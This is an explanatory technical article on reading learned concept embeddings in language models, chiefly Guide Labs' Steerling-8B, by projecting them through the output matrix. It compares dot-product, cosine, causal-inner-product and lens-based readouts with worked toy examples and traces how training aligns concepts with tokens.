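# Testing whether learned concept embeddings map onto related tokens

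## Concept embeddings, tokens and the question being tested

A concept embedding is a learned vector of a few thousand numbers that stands for one idea inside a language model. The idea may be a subject such as academic publishing, a style such as sarcasm, or something as narrow as British spelling. One quick way to find out what such a vector means is to multiply it by the matrix the model uses to choose which word to write. This gives a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a reader can look at the tokens with the highest scores. If a vector labelled "academic publishers" gives high scores to "Penguin", "Wiley" and "ISBN", the label looks right. It is less clear how often such matches occur and how much they prove.

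Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed case, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Their company, Guide Labs, built this eight-billion-parameter model around more than 130,000 concept embeddings. The publishing example comes from their instructions for a second language model that grades token lists, so it illustrates a good list and is not a measurement. They also plot real scores for a concept named "academic and commercial publishing". Its highest-scoring tokens include "ISBN", "Publisher", "Press", "Penguin" and "978" (the digits that open most ISBNs), along with a stray "engage".

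### From hidden state to token scores

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens, and Steerling-8B has 100,281. At each position in the text, a language model computes a vector called the hidden state, h, which carries information about the token there and its context. Each layer of the network modifies this vector, which has 4,096 entries in Steerling-8B.

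To write, the model has to turn the last hidden state into a choice among tokens. It does so with the output projection, a matrix W that has one row for every token in the vocabulary (other names for it are the unembedding and the language-modelling head). The model multiplies h entry by entry with the row for a token y and adds up the products:

ℓ_y = h · W_y

The sum ℓ_y is the token's logit, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The conversion is exponential, so a token whose logit is 2 higher than another's is about 7.4 times as probable. After the words "the paperback came out with", a competent model should produce a hidden state that gives "Penguin" a high logit and "breakpoints" a low one.

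A concept embedding has as many entries as a hidden state, so we can substitute it for h and compute a logit for every token without any input text. The k tokens with the highest logits are the vector's top-token list.

### Three origins of a concept embedding

Madsen and colleagues define a concept as something the model computes with, here a vector, paired with a description for people. The description consists of a short label, a one-sentence gloss and some characteristic words. The definition doesn't guarantee that the description fits the vector, and how much reason there is to doubt the fit depends on where the vector came from.

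Steerling-8B gets its vectors from a concept bottleneck, a layer where a model estimates how strongly each of a set of concepts is present and then computes its output from those estimates. Steerling-8B places this layer just before the output projection and adds a residual channel beside it for information the concepts miss.

About 33,000 of the vectors in that layer are known concepts, whose labels existed before training began. An automatic annotator had attached labels to each chunk of the training text, with chunks of about 150 tokens for web pages. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* explains that these labels are positive-only, so a label means that the concept is present somewhere in the chunk, but a missing label doesn't mean that it is absent. A chunk about a university press might carry the publishing label, but nothing would mark "Wiley"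 as the word that prompted it. This is weak supervision, whereas direct supervision would be a training loss that specified which tokens the publishing vector should favour.

Another 100,000 or so are discovered concepts. The model learns these vectors in the same training run, without labels, to represent what the known concepts leave out, and people name them afterwards if at all. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists discovered concepts such as British spelling, numbers written out as words, and broken Unicode. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes Codebook Features, another design that learns concepts inside the model without labels. It approximates each hidden state by a sparse combination of vectors from a learned codebook while the model trains on ordinary text.

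To find sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, a researcher freezes a trained model, records its hidden states on a large body of text, and trains a separate small network to express each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature. Madsen and colleagues object that nothing ties these features to the way the model makes its predictions, and they cite work in which autoencoders with different random seeds learned different sets of features. They are promoting a rival design, but the point about seeds is serious. It may also apply to the concepts their own model discovers, since no labels determine how the model should divide up what the known concepts don't cover.

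Concepts can also have mixed origins. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes a method for image models that extracts sparse features, then labels each with the closest term from a ready-made vocabulary.

### Earlier work

People were judging vectors by the words near them before today's language models existed. In the 2010s, programs such as word2vec learned one vector per word from the words that appeared around it, and people checked the result by listing a word's nearest neighbours. Those vectors belonged to words from the start, though, so they didn't need to be mapped onto the vocabulary.

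nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, crossed it for hidden states. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, and normally only the output of the last one meets the output projection. The post applied the projection to the layers in between and found that the results often made sense. As the model read "model with 175", the middle layers already favoured "million" as the next token, before the later layers settled on a comma. The method became known as the logit lens. The post is frank about its limits. Some early layers gave nonsense, and hidden states presumably hold information that no list of tokens can show. It also points out that the trick did not have to work. A model could do exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and then the projection would return gibberish in the middle. GPT-2 mostly keeps to one coordinate system, probably because each layer only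 adds a correction to what it receives.

The logit lens projects a state that one particular text produced, but the same projection also works on a model's fixed weights, without any text. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) gives the example of a 2025 method by Elhelo and Geva. This method projects the weights of attention heads (the parts of the network that move information between positions) into the vocabulary to identify relations such as country to capital.

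Concept bottlenecks developed separately from the practice of reading vectors as tokens. Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for classification, where a person could label every concept. In 2024, Ismail, who also co-wrote the Steerling paper, and other colleagues added a channel of unlabelled concepts so that the design could generate data as well as classify it. Steerling-8B connects the two lines of work because its concept embeddings are fixed weights directly in front of the output projection, and many have labels to compare with the tokens.

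### The question

A concept embedding here is a vector that stands for a concept and was trained for some purpose other than listing words. Multiplying it by the output projection gives every token a score, and the question is whether the k highest-scoring tokens share the concept's meaning.

The clause about purpose matters. If a loss had pushed the publishing vector towards "Wiley", finding "Wiley" on its list would show only that the optimiser did its job. The losses behind the vectors described above measure other things: whether the model detected publishing somewhere in a chunk, whether it predicted the text, whether a sum of vectors reproduced a hidden state. Madsen and colleagues include the token test among their measures for this reason, as a property that no training objective directly supervises. (Text prediction does run through the concept vectors and the output projection together,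 so a link between them would be no miracle.)

A negative answer is harder to interpret than a positive one. Madsen and colleagues count formal tone and step-by-step reasoning as concepts, and it is unclear which tokens should top the list for either. A list with no clear pattern might mean that the vector failed to capture its concept, or that the concept has no distinctive vocabulary.

Guide Labs already names discovered concepts by their vectors' top tokens. If those tokens cluster around SQL keywords or second-person pronouns, for example, it names the concept after them. The alternative is to collect texts on which a unit is active and have a language model describe what they have in common, which is slow and often produces poor descriptions. Feldhus and Kopf report that in the best-known attempt, on the neurons of GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 of 307,200 descriptions scored at least 0.8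 out of 1 when another model used them to predict each neuron's activity.

Auditing is another use. When Steerling-8B was asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* traced its answer to concepts including "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and, more oddly, "Small Number Representations". An auditor reading this breakdown relies on the concept labels, and the top tokens provide a way to check those labels without depending on the annotator. The accuracy of the labels matters more when somebody acts on the breakdown. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes identifying the concepts behind a harmful output and then suppressing them while the model is running.

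Steering means amplifying or suppressing a concept by adding its vector to the hidden state or subtracting it, which requires finding the right vector. In March 2026, Steerling-8B had no official way to look up a concept by name. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* (2026), a hands-on trial of the model, works around this by multiplying all the known concept embeddings by the output projection and searching the resulting tokens for keywords. Someone who wanted less talk of publishing could search for "ISBN" and suppress the matching concepts. This makes sense only if a vector's tokens indicate what steering with it will do.

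### Coherence, label match and effect

"The tokens are meaningful" can be any of three claims, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for the others.

Coherence is the claim that the tokens in a list belong together. A reader can judge this without a label, for example by recognising a theme in "Penguin", "Wiley" and "ISBN". Coherence is therefore the natural starting point for discovered concepts and SAE features, which don't have labels yet.

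Label match is the claim that the tokens fit a particular description. If the vector for publishing listed "orchid", "tulip" and "daffodil", the tokens would be coherent but would not match the label. For known concepts, Guide Labs has a language model rate the match from 1 to 5 and calls this measure Known Concept Alignment. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports a study in which human raters saw words that occur unusually often in the texts assigned to a concept and judged how well various names fitted them. These words came from the training data, not from a vector. For the same words, the concept's own label averaged 3.98 out of 5, while the label of a nearby concept in the same taxonomy averaged 2.08.

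Effect is the claim that the tokens predict what the vector does when the model is running. Adding the publishing vector to the hidden state immediately before the output projection shifts every logit in proportion to that token's score in the ranking, because the projection is linear, so this case needs no test. But steering in Steerling-8B also adds the vector at earlier layers. The remaining layers then transform the sum, so the resulting change in the logits may not match the ranking.

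A concept vector can affect a model's output in ways its label doesn't describe, or match its label without affecting the output. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" vector that has also picked up information about gender. The model's arithmetic would account exactly for that vector's contribution to each logit, but the label would still be incomplete. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the model's release, suggests that training concepts to agree with labels could make a model look interpretable while the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions, though the post includes no experiment. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that over 84% of the contribution to token scores on held-out text comes from the concept layer, which is evidence against the strongest form of this concern. But that figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it cannot show whether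 the publishing vector in particular does what its label suggests.

What activates a concept is also distinct from how the concept affects the output. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf separate tests of the two into input-based and output-based evaluation. For example, a publishing concept might activate on passages about libraries and push the model towards the names of presses. Its top-token list is evidence about its effect on the output, and could be entirely accurate about that effect while giving a poor idea of the passages that activate the concept.

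## Reading a concept embedding through the output projection

Making a top-token list takes one multiplication by the output projection W and one sort. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs writes the list for a concept embedding K_c as

T_k(c) = TopK(W K_c)

Steerling-8B has 33,744 known concept embeddings, according to the code in Classmethod's trial. One matrix product therefore produces about 3.4 billion scores, one for each pair of a known concept and a token. To save memory, Guide Labs stores the embeddings of discovered concepts as the product of two thin matrices, U = AB, so a reader has to multiply a concept's row of A by B to recover its embedding before applying W.

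This computation uses no input text, so anyone who runs the same procedure on the same weights gets the same list. But some people divide by the lengths of the vectors, some apply the model's normalisation first, and some merge duplicate tokens. These choices can change which token ranks highest.

### Why the scores are exact in front of the projection

At each position in the text, Steerling-8B estimates an activation between 0 and 1 for every known concept. It multiplies the embeddings of the most active concepts by their activations, adds the discovered concepts and the residual, and passes the sum to W. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each part and adding up the products. So a known concept with activation k_c contributes exactly

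k_c (K_c · W_y)

to the logit of token y. If the publishing concept has an activation of 0.3 and "ISBN" has a score of 10 on its list, the concept adds 3 to the logit of "ISBN". A different activation would rescale every contribution by the same positive factor, which leaves the order of the list alone.

This requires that nothing nonlinear is applied between the sum and W. The documentation for Guide Labs' software package is consistent with this, since it describes the sum as going directly into the projection.

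The projection gives a concept's exact contribution to each logit, but that contribution alone doesn't determine what the model writes. Adding 3 to the logit for "ISBN" multiplies its odds against an unaffected token by about 20, yet "ISBN" may remain an unlikely next token if the other terms in the sum leave its logit far below those of other tokens. The arithmetic is equally exact for a vector with no interpretable meaning. Guide Labs projected random neuron directions from three open-weight models and saw no clear pattern in the tokens.

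### A worked example

Suppose a model has hidden states with two entries and a vocabulary of five tokens, and its concept for publishing has the embedding K = (1, 0.5). The score for "the" is 1 × 1.6 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.40, and the other scores are calculated the same way. "Centred" in the table means that the mean of the five rows was first subtracted from each row.

| Token | Row of W | Dot product | Cosine | Centred dot product | Centred cosine |
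|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1.6, −0.4) | 1.40 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Penguin | (1, 0.2) | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| paperback | (0.8, 0.4) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| ISBN | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| breakpoint | (−0.7, 0.1) | −0.65 | −0.82 | −1.41 | −0.89 |

The token "the" ranks first by dot product but fourth by cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors. It ranks first by dot product because its row is almost twice as long as the row for "paperback". "Paperback" ranks first by cosine similarity, with a cosine of 1, because its row is exactly 0.8 times K.

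Both rankings are valid. The dot product shows which logits the vector raises most, so it is the one to use for predicting the vector's effect. In this model, the publishing concept raises "the" more than any other token. Cosine shows which rows point in nearly the same direction as K regardless of their norm, which is closer to what people mean when they call a word related to a concept. The last two columns show a defect in using cosine to name a concept.

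A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same vector to every row of W changes all the logits at a position by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) allows for this in its definition of the space that tokens and contexts share, by letting any constant vector be subtracted from the token rows. The choice of zero point for the rows is therefore arbitrary. In the example, the mean row is (0.72, 0.08). Subtracting it leaves the model's output unchanged and lowers every dot product by 0.76, so the dot-product ranking stays the same. But the cosines change by different amounts, and "paperback" drops from first to third while "Penguin" moves to first.

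### The causal inner product

Centring fixes the origin of the token rows but leaves a larger freedom in how they are stretched or rotated. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that applying any invertible matrix to all the token rows, and its inverse transpose to the hidden states, preserves the dot products between the two. The training loss depends on the vectors only through the predicted probabilities, so it is the same for every such version.

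Lengths and angles depend on the version. If we double the second entry of every token row in the toy model and halve the second entry of K, all five dot products stay the same. But by cosine, "ISBN" now comes first at 1.00 and "paperback" falls to 0.86.

Park and colleagues propose to choose a geometry by appeal to meaning. Some concepts can vary freely of each other: a word can switch from English to French without switching from male to female. They call such concepts causally separable, and they define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. To estimate it, they assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, learning its value on one of these concepts tells us nothing about its value on the other. This leads to a simple formula:

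⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(W)⁻¹ b

Here a and b are directions in the space of token rows, and Cov(W) is the covariance matrix of those rows across the vocabulary. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the rows vary a lot. Their conditions also allow other formulas. This one comes from setting a free diagonal matrix to the identity, and they say they have no principle for choosing the identity over other values.

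Using the causal geometry does not change the dot-product ranking in a top-token list. A concept embedding is in the space of hidden states and the token rows are in a separate space, and every permitted transformation preserves the dot product between them. Measures that use lengths or angles do change, such as the cosine between K and a token or the similarity of two concept embeddings. In the toy model, the cosines in the causal geometry are 0.88 for "ISBN", 0.63 for "Penguin", 0.47 for "the" and 0.24 for "paperback". Five tokens are far too few for a reliable covariance estimate, but four defensible procedures have now each ranked a different token first.

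The distinction between the two spaces also matters for vectors built from token rows. The difference between the rows for "queen" and "king" is a direction in token space. Park and colleagues multiply it by Cov(W)⁻¹ before adding it to a hidden state. They tested this on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with the prompt "Long live the", using the average of several such differences. Before the intervention, the most likely next token was "king". After the strongest intervention, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". The odds of "King" against "king" hardly changed, so the vector had changed gender with little effect on capitalisation.

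Their other main evidence is weaker. Across 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, most pairs of unrelated concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. To their surprise, the ordinary inner product also did fairly well, though it failed on Gemma-2B, where the causal version still worked. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a forum post that re-examined this line of work, reports that the orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it shouldn't. This is likely in high-dimensional spaces, since the cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically has a magnitude of around 0.016. The "queen" experiment is therefore a better reason to take the causal inner product seriously.

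*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the idea of concepts as directions is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Anyone who reports cosines between concept embeddings and tokens has chosen one of these hypotheses, often without noticing. The plain dot product avoids this choice, but its results include words like "the".

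### Common words

A common word has to score fairly well in many contexts. Training could achieve this by making the word's row in the output projection long, or by pointing it partly along a direction that most hidden states share. Either way, the word can rank high for unrelated concepts.

Park and colleagues found some evidence of this in LLaMA-2. They built a direction that leads from common words to rarer synonyms, for example from "bad" to "terrible". Under the ordinary inner product, it overlapped heavily with many concepts that should have been independent of it, and the causal inner product reduced most of those overlaps. So word frequency has its own direction among the token rows, and it distorts comparisons that don't account for it.

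One remedy is to subtract the average concept embedding from K before multiplying by W. Unlike subtracting the mean row, this changes the order of the tokens, because each token loses the score that the average concept would give it. If the average concept in the toy model were (0.6, −0.2), the adjusted vector would be (0.4, 0.7), and "the" would fall from first place to fourth, behind "paperback", "Penguin" and "ISBN". Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take a similar step when they extract concept vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They record the model's internal state just before it responds to a request to talk about a concept, then subtract the average over 100 other concepts. The adjusted scores help tell concepts apart, but they no longer equal what the original vector adds to each logit.

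### Normalisation and shared weights

Many language models normalise the hidden state just before the output projection. A common form, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size and then multiplies each entry by a learned number called the gain. Dividing a vector by its size doesn't change the order of its tokens, but applying the gain can. For example, gains of 0.5 and 2 turn K = (1, 0.5) into a vector proportional to (0.5, 1), which ranks "paperback" first and "the" fourth. Such a model uses the gain to score tokens, so a list that omits it ranks them by a different rule from the model's.

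Published recipes disagree on whether to normalise a vector before multiplying it by W. *LLM Microscope* (2025) defines the logit lens as multiplication by W with no normalisation. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also takes the hidden state before normalisation. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the corresponding normalisation layer only if the vector has not already come out of one. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the model's own final normalisation, as the model does when generating text. This last option is the easiest to defend for a complete hidden state. A single concept embedding K is harder to handle because the model normalises the whole sum that K is added to. Adding K changes both the size and direction of that sum, so its effect on the logits is only roughly proportional to the list of token scores, even at the last layer.

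Some models also use the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to score them at the output. Gemma-2B does this, and Park and colleagues suggest it as a possible reason the ordinary inner product failed for that model. Sharing the matrix removes some of the freedom described above, because shifting all the rows would change the input vectors as well as the output scores.

Sharing weights between the input embeddings and the output projection also brings the structure of the input embeddings into the token list. In *Aligned at the Start*, Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024) looked for clusters by linking each token's input vector to its nearest neighbours in T5, Albert and Llama-3. With wide neighbourhoods they found groups such as personal and place names, adverbs, sub-words and number symbols. With narrower ones the clusters depended more on word form. If a concept embedding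 points towards such a cluster, many of the cluster's tokens will enter the list together, and the list may look tidy because they have the same form. The same problem applies to Steerling-8B if its output projection is also its input embedding table.

### Fragments, duplicates and the choice of k

W has rows only for tokens, and many words aren't single tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no row of its own. Other tokens can be either whole words or parts of longer ones. Park and colleagues note that "bas" and "est" are French words for "down" and "east", but the same tokens also begin "basalt" and "estuary". When they steered towards "female" after the prompt "The prince matured and eventually became the", the top five tokens included "em" and "r" alongside "king". "Em" can begin "emperor", and "r" can begin "ruler" or "royal", so a rater who treats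 these fragments as noise would mark the list down because of how the tokeniser splits words.

Conversely, one word can occupy several places in the ranking. Before any steering, the five likeliest tokens after "Long live the" were "king", "King", "Queen", "queen" and an underscore, so two words took four of the five places. A tokeniser can also have separate tokens for "Press" with and without a leading space, and in a multilingual model the same meaning can appear once per language.

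*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* adds up the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches. *The Elephant in the Question* (2026) counts an object as found if the first token of any spelling of its name is among the top ten, and excludes pairs of objects whose names begin with the same token. Both methods require the target word in advance. For an unlabelled concept, a reader can merge variants that differ only in case or spacing, but would need another tool to identify translations.

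Gurnee and colleagues avoid much of the redundancy by approximating a vector as a sum of a few token directions with positive weights, usually no more than 25 of them. Once "Penguin" is in the sum, a second spelling of it adds little, so the method picks a token that adds something new instead. In the toy model, this method would need only the token "paperback", because K is exactly 1.25 times that token's row, and "the" would never appear. The method treats token rows as directions in hidden-state space, so it depends on the geometry of that space, as cosine similarity does. A token list can also miss most of a concept vector. In the layers they studied, these sums accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

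No single list length k suits every concept. A list of ten tokens covers about 0.01% of Steerling-8B's vocabulary and may contain only three words in several spellings. For a narrow concept such as British spelling, a long list continues past the relevant tokens into unrelated ones. Printing the scores next to the tokens helps. A drop after the sixth token, for example, suggests stopping there. If the scores have no drop, the list may just be the upper end of a smooth distribution, because sorting produces top tokens even when none are related to the concept.

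The top score also matters for steering. Guide Labs scales each concept's steering strength so that its largest direct effect on any logit equals a fixed target, because the same strength would move the logits much more for some concepts than for others. If a stray common word has the top score, that word's score determines the steering strength. With a target of 5 in the toy model, the logit for "the" would rise by 5 and the logit for "Penguin" by 3.9.

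### The negative end of the ranking

The lowest-scoring tokens are the ones that the vector lowers most, or raises least if all the scores are positive. They are not necessarily opposites of the concept. For example, the bottom tokens that Guide Labs plots for Steerling-8B's publishing concept include "problem", "breakpoints", "_eq" and some scraps of HTML. These may come from kinds of text, such as source code, where publishing terms are rare.

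The negative end causes trouble when someone subtracts a concept to suppress it. Subtracting K once in the toy model lowers "Penguin" by 1.10 and raises "breakpoint" by 0.65. Guide Labs' plot for the publishing concept shows the same side effect, with plain subtraction promoting "problem" and "breakpoints". The company's fix is to subtract only the positive scores:

ℓ_y → ℓ_y − s · max(0, a_y)

where a_y is token y's score for the concept embedding scaled to unit length, and s sets the strength of the suppression. Tokens with negative scores now keep their logits.

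This reduces the problem but doesn't fully remove it. Probabilities are relative, so "breakpoint" still rises by 1.10 relative to "Penguin" when only "Penguin" falls, compared with 1.75 under plain subtraction. Unlike plain subtraction, the cut-off at zero also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the rows. Centring the rows leaves the model's original predictions unchanged but gives "Penguin" a score of 0.34, so the same rule would lower it by much less.

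### Vectors from earlier layers

A sparse autoencoder feature often comes from the middle of a network, and steering vectors usually enter there too. Multiplying such a vector by W leaves out everything the later layers do. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, set out what is missing. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state it receives, so the logits are

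W · norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ) + … + F_L(h_L))

where h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ and each F is one layer's update. The logit lens sets all the updates to zero, so for a vector K added at layer ℓ, W K covers only the direct path to the output.

The first problem with zeroing the updates is that their average may be far from zero, in which case the projection receives a kind of vector that it never receives in normal use. Belrose and colleagues measured the resulting bias by averaging the predicted probabilities over a large amount of text and comparing them with the averages at the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits, always favouring certain tokens over others. On the same measure, the final outputs of a small Pythia model and a much larger one differed by 0.0068 bits. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in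 more than half the layers was often the last input token. A matrix shared between input and output would produce that kind of repetition in early layers, where the hidden state still resembles the input token's row in the matrix.

Coordinates can also drift from layer to layer, as nostalgebraist noted. Suppose an early layer of the toy model held the publishing concept rotated by a quarter turn, as (−0.5, 1). W would then rank "breakpoint" first and "the" last, though the model's later layers might rotate the vector back and use it. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) calls the failure at middle layers well documented. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) avoids the early layers by analysing only the last ten, where fragments of romanised words are legible.

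The tuned lens corrects for both problems by learning a matrix A_ℓ and an offset b_ℓ for each layer. It replaces h_ℓ with A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ, then applies the normalisation and W as usual. Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and train the matrix and offset so that the resulting probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias.

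Anyone applying the translator to a concept embedding K should drop the offset b_ℓ. The offset applies to complete hidden states, and adding K to a hidden state changes the translated vector by exactly A_ℓ K. Keeping b_ℓ would favour the same tokens in every concept's list.

Gurnee and colleagues use a different readout, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They nudge the hidden state at a layer, in the mathematical sense of taking derivatives, and work out how the final hidden state responds at the same position and all later ones. Averaging this response over positions and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J_ℓ per layer, and the readout is

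softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The J-lens reduces to the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. It has no offset, so J_ℓ K is a natural way to read a fixed vector K. This product estimates what adding K tends to make the model output, immediately or later, across many contexts.

The tuned lens learns from correlations with the final output, and Gurnee and colleagues find that it tends to "skip ahead" to the answer when the model works through unspoken steps. The J-lens recovers more of those steps. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the J-lens list moved from "arithmetic" to "nine" to "seven" with increasing depth, then switched in the last layers to the next piece of the word being copied. For a concept embedding, this means the same vector can produce quite different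 lists at different layers. In roughly the first third of the network, however, the J-lens lists are mostly uninterpretable, and in its basic form the method can find only concepts that have a single token.

More complex readouts don't always improve on the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens useful, though less reliable in early layers, and it agreed closely with the J-lens in the last few. *The Elephant in the Question* applied all three text readouts, along with the newer V-LENS, which returns pictures, to two models that handle both words and images. At the layer where the authors inserted the hidden states, the text readouts rarely had the object's name in their top ten. At the best later token, both the logit lens and the J-lens found the name for most questions in SenseNova-U1. In HunyuanImage-3.0, for which the authors had no J-lens, the logit lens found the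 name where the pictures didn't show the object. The authors fitted the tuned lens and the J-lens on only 200 passages of plain text, which may have limited how well both performed.

The plain projection with the right normalisation is probably good enough for a vector in the last few layers. For a vector from the middle of the network, the J-lens is better suited to showing which tokens the vector promotes, because its matrix comes from the effects of changing the hidden state. But it averages over contexts and assumes small changes, while steering often makes large ones. *Beyond the Training Horizon* pairs its logit-lens readings with interventions on the hidden states, because the model may not use a value that can be read from them.

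## Why alignment can arise without direct supervision

If a concept vector for publishing ranks "ISBN" above "breakpoint", training must have put the vector in the right place, even though nobody specified which tokens belong to publishing, because the arithmetic of ranking tokens doesn't guarantee that order. Steerling-8B is a good case for studying how this happens because Guide Labs has published its architecture, its losses and several experiments that changed one part of the training at a time. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* concludes that alignment comes from optimising the losses together and not from any one of them. That seems right, but text prediction pulls a concept embedding towards tokens more directly than the paper suggests, and the last stage of training did use lists of tokens.

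### The concept module

The concept module sits between the hidden state h and the output projection W. Written out, the sum that it passes to W is

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The known part is k̂ = Σ k_i K_i, the discovered part is û = Σ u_j U_j, and the residual is ε = h − k̂ − û.

The pretraining configuration lists 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 discovered ones, three times as many. The released code has 33,744 rows, which may come from rounding up to a multiple of 16. Guide Labs also tried five discovered concepts per known one in a smaller model and saw no measurable gain.

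A small network, the detector, computes the activations of the known concepts from h. Its weights are separate from the embeddings K, so in principle it could learn to recognise publishing perfectly while K_c, the embedding for publishing, stayed as random as it started. Good detection therefore doesn't guarantee a good token list.

Steerling-8B is a masked diffusion model, so training hides some of the tokens and the model predicts them from the rest. The target at each hidden position is the token that belongs there, not the one after it. Steerling-8B also uses W as its input embedding table, so clusters of similar-looking tokens like those that Khatir and colleagues found could make its lists look tidier than they should.

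### The four losses

Pretraining minimises a weighted sum of four losses, and K_c is affected by fewer of them than one might expect.

The concept loss trains the detector from the passage labels. It combines the activations of concept c at all the tokens in a chunk into one probability that the concept occurs somewhere:

P_c = 1 − Π_t (1 − k_c,t)

The loss is small when P_c is close to 1 for a labelled chunk and close to 0 for an unlabelled one. Guide Labs describes a missing label as unknown, but the formula treats it as a 0. The detector can reach a given P_c in many ways. In a chunk of 150 tokens, an activation of 0.95 on "Wiley" alone gives P_c = 0.95, and so does an activation of 0.02 on every token. The loss doesn't specify which tokens should have high activations, and it doesn't include K_c.

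The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to match h − k̂_GT, where k̂_GT is the sum of the embeddings of the concepts in the chunk's labels. K_c appears in this target, but Guide Labs blocks the gradient so that only the discovered part changes. The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and discovered parts, and also updates only the discovered part.

This leaves the language-modelling loss, which is the cross-entropy between the model's predictions and the hidden tokens. The model computes these predictions from h̄, which contains K_c. The language-modelling loss is the only one of the four that can change K_c.

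This loss connects K_c to tokens, as its gradient shows. Guide Labs writes that the loss doesn't connect token predictions to the concept vocabulary, which is true only in the strict sense that it contains no concept names.

### What text prediction does to a concept embedding

The paper doesn't write out the gradient, but it follows from the chain rule. The simplest case is a module without a residual, which is how Guide Labs described the design in December 2025. The logits at position t are then W(k̂_t + û_t), and K_c enters them multiplied by its activation k_c,t. For cross-entropy, the derivative with respect to the logits is the predicted distribution minus the correct answer. Up to a constant factor, the gradient is

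∂L/∂K_c = Σ_t k_c,t Wᵀ(p_t − e_y)

The sum runs over the hidden positions. Here p_t is the vector of predicted probabilities at position t, and e_y is a vector with a 1 for the correct token y and 0 for every other token. Gradient descent moves K_c in the opposite direction:

change in K_c ∝ Σ_t k_c,t (W_y − Σ_v p_t,v W_v)

The bracket is the row of the token that occurred minus the average of all rows, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. K_c therefore moves towards the rows of tokens that occur where the concept is active, to the extent the model didn't already predict them.

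The toy model from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose K_c starts at (0, 0), the concept is fully active and the hidden token is "Penguin". The model gives "the" a probability of 0.5, "breakpoint" 0.2, and "Penguin", "paperback" and "ISBN" 0.1 each. The expected row is (0.93, −0.11). Subtracting it from the row for "Penguin", (1, 0.2), gives an update of (0.07, 0.31). With a step size of 1, the scores on the concept's list become:

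| Token | Predicted probability | Score after one step |
|---|---|---|
| paperback | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Penguin | 0.1 | 0.13 |
| ISBN | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.01 |
| breakpoint | 0.2 | −0.02 |

One occurrence of "Penguin" put all three publishing words at the top, with "paperback" ahead of "Penguin" itself. The rows for the three words point in similar directions, so moving towards one also moves partly towards the others. "The" gains nothing because the model already expected it, so the expected row is weighted heavily towards its row. A common word can still appear on a list if it is more common around the concept than the model predicts, or if its row lies close to the rows of the concept's words.

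The same loss also moves the rows of W. At each position where "Penguin" is the right answer, it moves the row for "Penguin" towards h̄. If h̄ contains a good deal of K_c at those positions, the row and the concept embedding move towards each other.

The labels affect this process only through the activations. Without the concept loss, the concepts would be interchangeable, because swapping the detectors and embeddings of two concepts would leave the model able to predict the text equally well. A vector might still come to favour publishing words, but nothing would place it at the index labelled "publishing". The concept loss ties the label to an activation pattern, and the language-modelling loss ties tokens to the same pattern. Guide Labs describes this joint effect, which amounts to an indirect signal about tokens.

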